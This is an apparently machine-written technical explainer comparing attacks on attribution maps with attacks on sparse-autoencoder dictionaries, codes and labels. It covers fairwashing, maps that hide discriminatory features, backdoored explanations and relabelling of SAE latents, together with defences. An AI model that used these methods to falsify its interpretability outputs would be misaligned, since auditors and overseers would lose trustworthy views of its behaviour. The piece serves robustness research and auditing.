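# How manipulating a sparse dictionary differs from manipulating an attribution map

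## What are an attribution map and a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean to attack one?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through millions or billions of numerical operations, none of which comes with a description in words. Researchers use attribution maps and sparse autoencoders to try to supply such descriptions. An attribution map scores each part of one input for how much it contributed to the model's output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a newer tool used mostly for large language models, is a small additional network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of active items from a fixed dictionary, each with a label in words.

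People act on both kinds of explanation, so someone may gain by falsifying them. Attribution maps proved easy to falsify. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), it is well documented that an adversary can produce arbitrary maps while hardly changing the prediction. The same can't be assumed of SAEs, because an SAE has more parts than an attribution map and they don't all respond to attack in the same way.

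### Attribution maps

Suppose a model $f$ maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a single number, such as an image classifier's score for "dog". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output, measured against a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. Once the method and baseline are chosen, the attribution map depends only on the model and the input, and it has no trained parameters of its own.

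The plainest method uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each part of the input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output. Their score for a pixel is the size of its derivative,

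$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

and a single backward pass through the network yields the scores for all pixels.

Using the gradient as an attribution fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of 0 even though $x$ alone produced the rise.

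Multiplying the gradient by the input, $a_i = x_i \,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, gives what *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the example it is no help, since twice zero is still zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

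$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

From baseline 0 to input 2, the derivative is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average derivative, one half, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full increase in $f$. In general, the scores of integrated gradients add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

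Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, appear often in this literature. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple interpretable model to the network's behaviour around one input and takes the scores from that model. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among the parts of the input.

Completeness is only one equation for $n$ unknown scores, so different sets of scores can satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assign one half to each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. With baseline $(1,0)$, they assign 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The scores sum to 1 in both maps, and both maps are correct; they differ because they compare the input with different baselines.

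### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE explains an activation, the vector of numbers inside the model at one layer and one token (a word or a piece of one). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small networks that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, works when few features are active at once, and it is why an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions.

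A sparse dictionary often has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with 8 and 32 times as many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the supposition that every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown set. They train an autoencoder to find the set. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, with $h$ for the activation, the encoder computes

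$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The vector $z$ is the code. Its coordinates are the latents, most of them zero for any given activation. The columns $d_i$ of the decoder matrix are the dictionary, one direction for each latent, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

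$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes with too much in them. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

Early SAEs penalise the sum of the latent values, the L1 norm. Making every direction ten times longer and every latent ten times smaller would cut this penalty by nine tenths without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one. Others instead penalise the number of active latents, the L0 norm, which rescaling doesn't change.

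The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. It acts on the raw encoder outputs, or pre-activations, and there are three common rules:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, keeps the $k$ largest and needs no sparsity penalty, since $k$ already fixes the number of active latents.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, keeps a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own threshold.

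Under TopK, a latent can drop out because another latent grew, whereas under JumpReLU, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation. Some SAEs combine the two methods. Those in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) train with a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, then switch to a fixed threshold after training.

Labelling the latents is a separate step. Cunningham and colleagues collect texts on which a latent is active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. A language model then uses this description to predict the latent's values on other texts, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Scores vary widely. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, a label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and a label about actions performed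 by a subject or object scored −0.11. A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scores well.

### Three targets in place of one

A sparse dictionary and its labels are the same for every input, but the code changes with the input, because it is computed by passing that input through the model and then through the encoder. When somebody uses an SAE to find out what a model is representing at a given moment, they look at the code, which is as specific to one input as any gradient map. Writers often call attribution maps "local" because each belongs to one input, and dictionaries "global" because they belong to the whole model, but this contrast is only half right because it leaves out the code.

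An attribution method therefore offers an attacker one target, the map, and an SAE offers three: the dictionary, the code and the labels. A dictionary in two dimensions is enough to show how they come apart. Let

$$d_1 = (1,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1), \quad d_3 = (0.6,\,0.8),$$

all of length one, with no decoder bias, and give the latents the invented labels "law", "medicine" and "poison". Now take the activation $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The code $(0,0,1)$ rebuilds it exactly, because $h$ is $d_3$. The code $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ rebuilds it exactly as well, from $d_1$ and $d_2$ together. So does every blend of the two: for any $t$ between 0 and 1, the code $(0.6(1-t),\ 0.8(1-t),\ t)$ has no reconstruction error at all. One person sees "poison" and another sees "law" and "medicine", and the error cannot tell them who has the better explanation. Elhage and colleagues note the same ambiguity in superposition,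 where several active features can interfere so that one activation vector has more than one possible reconstruction. It is also a close cousin of the slack in completeness. The sum is fixed and the split is free.

Both codes are exact, so the choice between them depends on sparsity. The code with $d_3$ alone has one active latent and values that sum to 1, while the other has two active latents and values that sum to 1.4, so both penalties are lower for "poison". TopK with $k=1$ excludes the two-latent code. With $k=2$, the TopK loss is the same for both codes, because it consists only of reconstruction error and neither has any.

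An SAE computes its code by applying one matrix and one rule, rather than searching for the best code. Suppose the encoder measures how far $h$ points along each direction, as in Cunningham and colleagues' design, where the encoder and decoder share their weights. The pre-activations are then 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. ReLU without a bias keeps all three and reconstructs $(1.2, 1.6)$, twice the activation. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.9 keeps only $d_3$ and reconstructs $h$ exactly. It also reconstructs the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ exactly, each from its own direction. A ReLU encoder could suppress the surplus latents with a negative bias, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this makes the latents that should be active too small.

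Sparsity doesn't guarantee meaning either. If a dictionary had a direction for every possible angle, it could reconstruct any activation without error using just one latent, whatever the activation stood for. Gao and colleagues make this point about infinitely wide dictionaries, which they call "completely structure-less".

In the example, an attacker can change the code, the dictionary or a label without changing the reconstruction error. Getting the encoder to output $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ changes the code. Deleting $d_3$ changes the dictionary, so "poison" disappears from every future explanation while $d_1$ and $d_2$ still rebuild the activation perfectly. Renaming the latent "cooking" changes only a label. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and this toy example cannot show how far their error restrains an attacker.

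### What counts as an attack

An attack on an explanation can be described by what the attacker may change, what must stay the same, and what the attack leads the reader to believe. An input attack changes the input, a model attack changes the model's weights, and a dictionary attack changes the SAE itself, including its labels. Attribution methods are open to input and model attacks, but only an SAE is open to a dictionary attack.

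Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, state input attacks on codes as optimisation problems. They distinguish co-operative settings, where the provider and the user of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their goals conflict. Let $x_1$ be a text with code $z_1$, and $x_1'$ an altered text with code $z_1'$. The untargeted attack is

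$$\max_{x_1'} \; d_z(z_1, z_1') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon ,$$

where $d_x$ counts the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. In their experiments the attacker may replace or append a single token. The targeted attack keeps the constraint and makes $z_1'$ resemble the code of an unrelated text $x_2$. For whole codes, $d_z$ is the share of the $k$ most active latents that the two codes do not have in common; for a single latent, the goal is to switch it on or off.

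The formula for an attack on a sparse dictionary constrains only the edit, so the model's output and activation may change. Li and colleagues defend this by assuming that small edits change meaning only slightly. That is reasonable on average, but adding the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. An attack on an attribution map usually has to leave the prediction unchanged, so that the reader sees a familiar output with a false explanation. Because the conditions differ, success rates for the two kinds of attack do not measure the same thing.

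Li and colleagues' distance is also of little use for measuring what a reader believes, because it counts which latents changed and ignores their labels. Cunningham and colleagues found several latents that are active on apostrophes, each in its own context, such as "I'll" or "don't". Swapping one of these for another would count as a change, but the reader would still conclude that the text contains an apostrophe. Relabelling, by contrast, misleads the reader without changing the code.

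Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions, and gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this. An attacker who changes a model's weights to alter these maps must therefore also change its output on some inputs, though these may be inputs that nobody checks. A sparse code is computed from activations, which can change while every output stays the same. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can transform a network's word vectors and undo the transformation in the next weights, which changes the activations but not the outputs. If the two-dimensional model were altered in this way to swap its coordinates, the activation $(1,0)$ would become $(0,1)$. The old SAE would reconstruct it without error, but the active feature would be "medicine" instead of "law". This attack works only if the old SAE is still in use, since a new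 one trained on the altered model would learn the swapped directions.

| | Attribution map | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | one output on one input | one activation, at one layer and token |
| Same for every input | the method and the choice of baseline | the encoder, the dictionary and the labels |
| Computed for each input | the map | the code |
| Accuracy condition | scores add up to the change in output (integrated gradients) | weighted directions add up, nearly, to the activation |
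| Left open by that condition | how the parts share the credit | which latents are active, and what their labels say |
| Targets | the map | the dictionary, the code, the labels |
| What an attacker may change | the input or the model | the input, the model or the SAE |

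## What did the attacks on attribution maps show?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers attacked attribution maps first by altering the input and then by altering the model. Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, where a reader can see at a glance that the highlighted area has moved.

### Changing the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can alter an image imperceptibly so that the network predicts the same label but the explanation is substantially different. Their attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

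$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged predicted label},$$

where $I$ is the map and $D$ measures how far two maps differ. The first condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Many of their examples use $\epsilon = 8$, where pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 255.

One attack lowers the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. The test set was 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and the classifier was a small pretrained network called SqueezeNet. The attacks worked against simple gradients, DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network, and integrated gradients,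 which were the hardest of the three to attack. They never changed the predicted label and barely changed the network's confidence. In one example, the network classified the image as a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. Ghorbani and colleagues count how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stay in the top 1,000. Random noise with $\epsilon = 8$ already brought this overlap below 30 per cent on average for all three methods, but left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that a person would draw a different conclusion from the map. The attacks lowered the overlap further, and the one aimed at the centre of mass also visibly moved the highlighted area, which random noise did not do.

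Example-based explanations had the same weakness. Influence functions explain a prediction by listing the training images that contributed most to it. On 200 test images of roses and sunflowers, an attack with $\epsilon = 8$ left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower, the new list consisted of pink and red roses, although the network classified the image as a sunflower with higher confidence than before the attack.

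Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because the network's gradient changes over the tiny distance between the two images, so the difference doesn't mean that the attribution method malfunctioned. The reader's mistake is to assume that two images have the same explanation because they look alike and get the same label.

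Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the whole map in advance. Their attack minimises

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the map that the attacker wants, $g$ the network's outputs for all classes, and $\gamma$ the weight given to keeping those outputs still. This is a stricter demand than an unchanged label, because the scores of the losing classes have to stay put as well. For each of six attribution methods they altered 100 random ImageNet images, using a network called VGG-16, and took the target map from another random image. A photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. In a further demonstration the map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it. Every classification stayed the same, and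 the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Three other networks and a second dataset gave comparable results.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the reverse attack, which makes a network choose a particular wrong class while keeping the map similar to that of the original image. Some researchers had hoped to use maps to detect images altered to cause a misclassification, because such images often have visibly odd maps. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the attribution method, and tested 1,000 ImageNet images on two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with four attribution methods of different kinds. The network chose the attacker's class in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98.

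To compare two maps, they divided the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. The average ratio was above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for one. They took 0.5 as the threshold for a plausible map, following a convention from object detection. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share two thirds of their area. On a competition-winning classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven diseases, the average ratios were above 0.62.

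Completeness does not rule this out for integrated gradients, although it fixes the total of the scores. If two maps use the same baseline and explain the same output, their totals differ by exactly the change in that output. The individual scores must then differ by at least that much altogether, and Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a classifier with two classes. But a viewer normally sees the map for whichever class the network chose, so the two maps may explain different outputs. If a network gives 0.98 to "harmless mole" on the original image and 0.98 to "melanoma" on the altered one, the two maps can have nearly the same total.

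An altered image with a normal map can still be detected by other means. Zhang and colleagues also tried feature squeezing, a defence that compares the network's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy. When the simplification was a light blur, the defence caught 98.6 and 99.0 per cent of the images made to fool two of the attribution methods. After they adapted the attack to the defence, it caught only 16.5 and 3.4 per cent, and the maps still looked normal.

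### Changing the model

An input attack must be repeated for every image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, instead retrained the classifier so that its maps were false on images the attacker had never seen. They added a penalty on the maps to the ordinary classification loss and fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They targeted Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer into a coarse map, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back from the output one layer at a time.

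One version of the attack retrained networks so that their maps highlighted the frame of every picture, whatever it showed. On 10,000 validation images, Grad-CAM maps met the success threshold in 89 per cent of cases for VGG19, 97 per cent for ResNet50 and 82 per cent for DenseNet121. With LRP, the figures were 88, 83 and 27 per cent. Heo and colleagues set the thresholds themselves, so the differences between networks are more informative than the absolute rates. A harder version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures containing both. With LRP, this worked in about 95 per cent of cases on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121. In practice, at least with this method of retraining, an attacker could not always produce the desired map.

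Heo and colleagues found that altering a network to manipulate its attribution maps lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points, or about one point when an answer counted as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses. The largest drop was three points, from 76.1 to 73.0 per cent, on ResNet50. An auditor who receives only the altered network doesn't have the original accuracy for comparison.

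Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps accurate. Using one manipulated DenseNet121, they disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction. When they followed the original map, the manipulated network responded almost exactly as the original had. When they followed the new map, the prediction degraded less than if they had picked pixels at random. The network was still using the same parts of the image, but the new map highlighted other parts. They also manipulated a classifier of personal income for which LRP gave high scores to race and sex, which someone would have an obvious motive to hide. Afterward, its accuracy was essentially the same and the map showed neither.

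### Why the owner of a model has so much freedom

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain why this is possible and argue that in principle it need not reduce accuracy. An image with $D$ pixel values is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, and most points in that space look like static. They make the common assumption that real images lie on a surface $S$ with a much smaller dimension $d$.

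Training and testing take place on the surface $S$, so they determine the model's outputs there and how fast those outputs change along it. They don't constrain how fast the outputs change in the $D-d$ independent directions that lead off the surface.

Anders and colleagues then prove that an attacker can set these remaining rates of change at will. Near any point of $S$, choose coordinates in which the surface is the set where the last $D-d$ coordinates are zero. Take the original function $f$ on the surface and extend it by

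$$F(x) = f(x_1,\dots,x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i\, x_i ,$$

where each $v_i$ is a number of the attacker's choice, which may vary smoothly from place to place on $S$. On the surface every $x_i$ in the sum is zero, so $F$ equals $f$ and no test on real data can tell them apart. But the derivative of $F$ in direction $i$ is $v_i$. A standard technique blends these local extensions into one smooth function on the whole space and keeps both properties.

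The rest is counting. A gradient map has $D$ entries in these coordinates, and the attacker can match $D-d$ of them to a target exactly. The other $d$ are out of reach. If the maps are scaled so that no entry can be wrong by more than 1, the mean squared error between the manipulated map and the target is at most

$$\frac{d}{D}.$$

With 1,000 pixel values and a surface of 20 dimensions, for example, the error is at most 0.02. This is a weak guarantee for a target that highlights only a few pixels. The error is averaged over all entries, so even a blank map would be close to such a target.

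A loan example from the same paper shows the mechanism with three numbers. A bank scores applicants by gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and by income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so gender dominates. The bank then adds the tax each applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity

$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times this quantity, the weights on gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Gender now looks negligible in the gradient map, although the bank discriminates exactly as before.

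Two simple checks would expose this bank's manipulation. The first is to test the model on inputs unlike the data. For an invented applicant with an income of 1 and tax of 0.5, the added term is −100, which outweighs everything else in the score. The second is to add up the scores of features that always move together. Under gradient times input, the score for income is 400.1 times income and the score for tax is −400 times income, so they sum to 0.1 times income, as before the manipulation. For images, which have thousands of pixels and lie on a curved surface, nobody knows in advance which directions to test or which scores to add.

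The theorem covers gradients, gradient times input and one form of LRP, and it establishes only that a suitable function exists. To test whether training could find one, Anders and colleagues manipulated classifiers on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (objects and animals). They aimed for the map to show the number 42 for every input. The resulting maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, and the mean squared change in the outputs was about 0.001. A single manipulated model produced false maps for gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though the theorem does not cover integrated gradients.

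LIME and SHAP usually work without gradients, using the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Many of these copies resemble no real record, so the two methods depend even more directly on the model's behaviour off the data. Sarpong and Commey count a 2019 attack on both methods by Slack and colleagues among the standard analyses of how attribution fails. In that attack, the model discriminates on inputs that look real and gives harmless outputs on those that look artificial, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless behaviour. LIME can also be unstable without an attack. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that mild random noise on handwritten digits hardly changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, LIME's most of all.

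An attacker who controls the model can choose which maps to falsify. Anders and colleagues note that their training objective allows different targets for different parts of the data. An attacker could use this to build a backdoor by setting false targets only for images that contain a small, chosen mark. The maps would be accurate on unmarked images, including the auditor's whole test set, and false whenever the mark appeared.

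### What the defences secured

Dombrowski and colleagues trace their attack to sharp bends in the network's surfaces of equal output, and their defence is to smooth the network when computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big),$$

a curve that rounds off the kink more gently the smaller $\beta$ is. The predictions still come from the original network. With $\beta$ around 1, the map of an attacked image returned to something close to the original map. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps also did much less damage. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, protected about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

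Smoothing also makes it harder for the model's owner to manipulate maps without losing accuracy. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to falsify its plain gradient maps, the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly falsified only after the network had lost about 10 per cent of its top-five accuracy, compared with about 1 per cent in their other attacks. An auditor would probably notice such a loss. The result comes from one network and one type of manipulation, and the retraining targeted plain gradients, so an attack designed for SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less. Smoothing also changes what the map explains. Sarpong and Commey describe a trade-off between fidelity to the model at a single point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

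All of this evidence comes from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could overturn it. A certified ranking would guarantee that the top $k$ pixels stay the top $k$ under every perturbation up to a given size. Dombrowski and colleagues' theory is a starting point. It shows that a smoothed gradient map, scaled to length one, can change by at most some limit $B$ between nearby images with the same output. If the pixel ranked $k$ leads the next by more than $2B$, no perturbation between such images can reverse them. $B$ is proportional to $\beta$ and to a constant that depends on the network's weights, so the guarantee may be too loose to use on a large network. It also assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't protect against someone who changes the weights.

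Robust training protected attribution maps against some attacks but not others. Zhang and colleagues retrained one of their four attribution methods, which is itself a neural network, on attacked images. Its maps of attacked images then became easy to tell from normal ones, and its maps of ordinary images hardly changed. Plain gradients can't be retrained like this because they have no parameters of their own. Training the classifier to resist altered inputs doesn't stop its owner from manipulating its maps. Heo and colleagues manipulated the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet50 trained this way, and the model kept its resistance to altered inputs.

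A defender can also compare maps from several attribution methods, because an image altered to keep one map normal rarely keeps the others normal. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target all the methods at once. Disagreement between maps is also weak evidence of an attack, since maps that haven't been manipulated disagree too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

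Anders and colleagues' defence follows from their theorem. If the attacker's freedom lies in the directions that leave the data surface, the defence can remove them from the map and keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. In the loan example, the unmanipulated and manipulated weights then produce the same map, about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. On images, the projected maps of the original and manipulated classifiers looked much alike, and they remained considerably harder to falsify even when the attacker trained against the projection.

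This requires an estimate of where the data surface is. For the two simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR10 was too sparse for that, so they trained an autoencoder on the images, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that estimating the surface for ImageNet takes a lot of computation and is challenging. The auditor must also make the estimate from data that the model's owner hasn't tampered with. SHAP can similarly average only over feature values that could plausibly occur together, but Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating high-dimensional conditional averages.

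In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey trace failures like these to choices built into each attribution method, such as the baseline or the altered inputs on which it queries the model. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist is useful when the provider of an explanation is honest, but the bank in the loan example could report its method, baseline and features truthfully and the map would still hide the discrimination. Apart from one 2025 paper, the literature they survey ends in 2024, so it does not show whether anyone has since found a better defence.

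### Four lessons to test on dictionaries

1. An unchanged output does not fix the explanation. The value of a function at one point leaves its gradient there open.
2. Whoever controls the model can choose the explanation, within the limits of what retraining can achieve.
3. Behaviour away from the data is free for the attacker to use. It costs the attacker something only if somebody tests the model there or removes those directions from the explanation.
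4. A normal-looking explanation is no sign of a normal input. An attacker who can compute the explanation can make its normal appearance one of the goals of the attack.

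## Does a sparse code change as easily as a gradient?

A gradient map consists of slopes, and a function's slope can change completely while its value hardly changes. A sparse code depends on the value of an activation, so an attacker who alters the input can change the code only by changing the activation. How much the code changes depends on the encoder. With ReLU, the code changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the activation. With TopK and JumpReLU, no such multiple exists, and an arbitrarily small change in the activation can swap one latent for another.

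### Slopes and values

On a graph, the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

looks like a straight line, because its ripples are only a thousandth of a unit high. Its slope is $1 + \cos(1000x)$. At $x = 0$ the slope is 2, and at $x = 0.00314$ it is 0, although $f$ has risen by only 0.00314 in between. Anyone who reads the slope as the importance of $x$ would reach opposite conclusions at two points that are practically the same. A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ moves the value by at most $a$ but the slope by up to $a\omega$, so a tiny ripple can produce any slope if its frequency is high enough. Checking outputs to some tolerance therefore puts no limit on the gradient.

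With two inputs, the gradient can change while the output stays exactly the same. Let $F(x,y) = y + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. At $(0,0)$ the output is 0 and the gradient is $(1,1)$. At $(\pi/1000, 0)$ the output is still 0, but the gradient is $(-1,1)$, so the score of $x$ has changed sign.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, which in the example is the wavy line $y = -0.001\sin(1000x)$. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. For a smoothed network whose gradient does not vanish nearby, they prove that

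$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0),$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and $d_S$ is the distance between the two points along the surface. The wavy line has a curvature of 1,000 at its crests, and a walk of less than 0.004 along it turns the gradient by a right angle.

The inequality gives little protection to an ordinary ReLU network. The network's surfaces of equal output are flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The distance between two images along such a surface can also be much longer than the straight line between them, so images that look identical may still be far apart along the surface.

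Integrated gradients are steadier, because averaging the slope cancels many of the ripples. With a baseline of $-1$, the score of $x$ in the one-variable example only goes from 1.001 to 1.004 between the two points. This may partly explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack. They can still be manipulated when there are several inputs, because bends in the function along the path can move credit from one input to another.

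### From the activation to the code

An SAE encoder computes the code from the activation alone, without taking a derivative, so the same activation always has the same code. To change the code, an attacker who alters only the input must therefore move the activation at the layer that the SAE explains. The attacker can do this while keeping the model's output constant, because many different activations can lead to the same output. The layers before the SAE can also turn a small edit to the input into a large movement of the activation. The bounds below concern only how much the code changes for a given movement of the activation.

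For a ReLU encoder the bound takes a few lines. Let $w_i$ be the encoder's weights for latent $i$, which form row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. If the activation moves from $h$ to $h + \delta$, pre-activation $i$ changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$, and the bias cancels. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, since it either leaves a number alone or raises it to zero. The latent therefore changes by at most $|w_i \cdot \delta|$. Squaring these changes and adding them up over all latents gives

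$$\|z' - z\| \;\le\; \|W_{\text{enc}}\,\delta\| \;\le\; \|W_{\text{enc}}\|\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $\|W_{\text{enc}}\|$, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz, and the factor its Lipschitz constant.

The constant depends on how long the rows are and how many point in similar directions. In the two-dimensional dictionary used earlier, with encoder rows $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, no single latent can change by more than the activation moves. But a movement along $d_3$ changes the three latents by 0.6, 0.8 and 1 times its length, so the whole code changes by $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64 + 1} = \sqrt 2$ times that length. For $m$ latents with rows of length one in $n$ dimensions, the constant is at least $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 5.7 when there are 32 times as many latents as dimensions,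 as in some SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated rows raise it further, and 100 copies of the same row make it at least 10. Trained rows needn't have length one, but anyone who has the SAE can calculate the constant directly as the encoder's spectral norm.

This bound limits the size of the change in the code, but it doesn't guarantee that the same latents stay active. A pre-activation that goes from $-0.001$ to $0.001$ activates a latent while hardly changing the code's values. The attack measure of Li and colleagues depends only on which latents rank highest, so it can register a large change even where the Lipschitz bound is tight. For example, if two latents are nearly tied for the last place in the ranking's top group, one can replace the other even though a ReLU encoder hardly changes their values.

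### Encoders that jump

JumpReLU has no Lipschitz constant because a latent jumps from zero to its threshold $\theta$. With the threshold of 0.9 used earlier, a pre-activation that rises from just below 0.9 to just above it changes the latent by about 0.9. That is about 900 times the change in the pre-activation if the pre-activation rose by 0.001, and about 900,000 times if it rose by a millionth.

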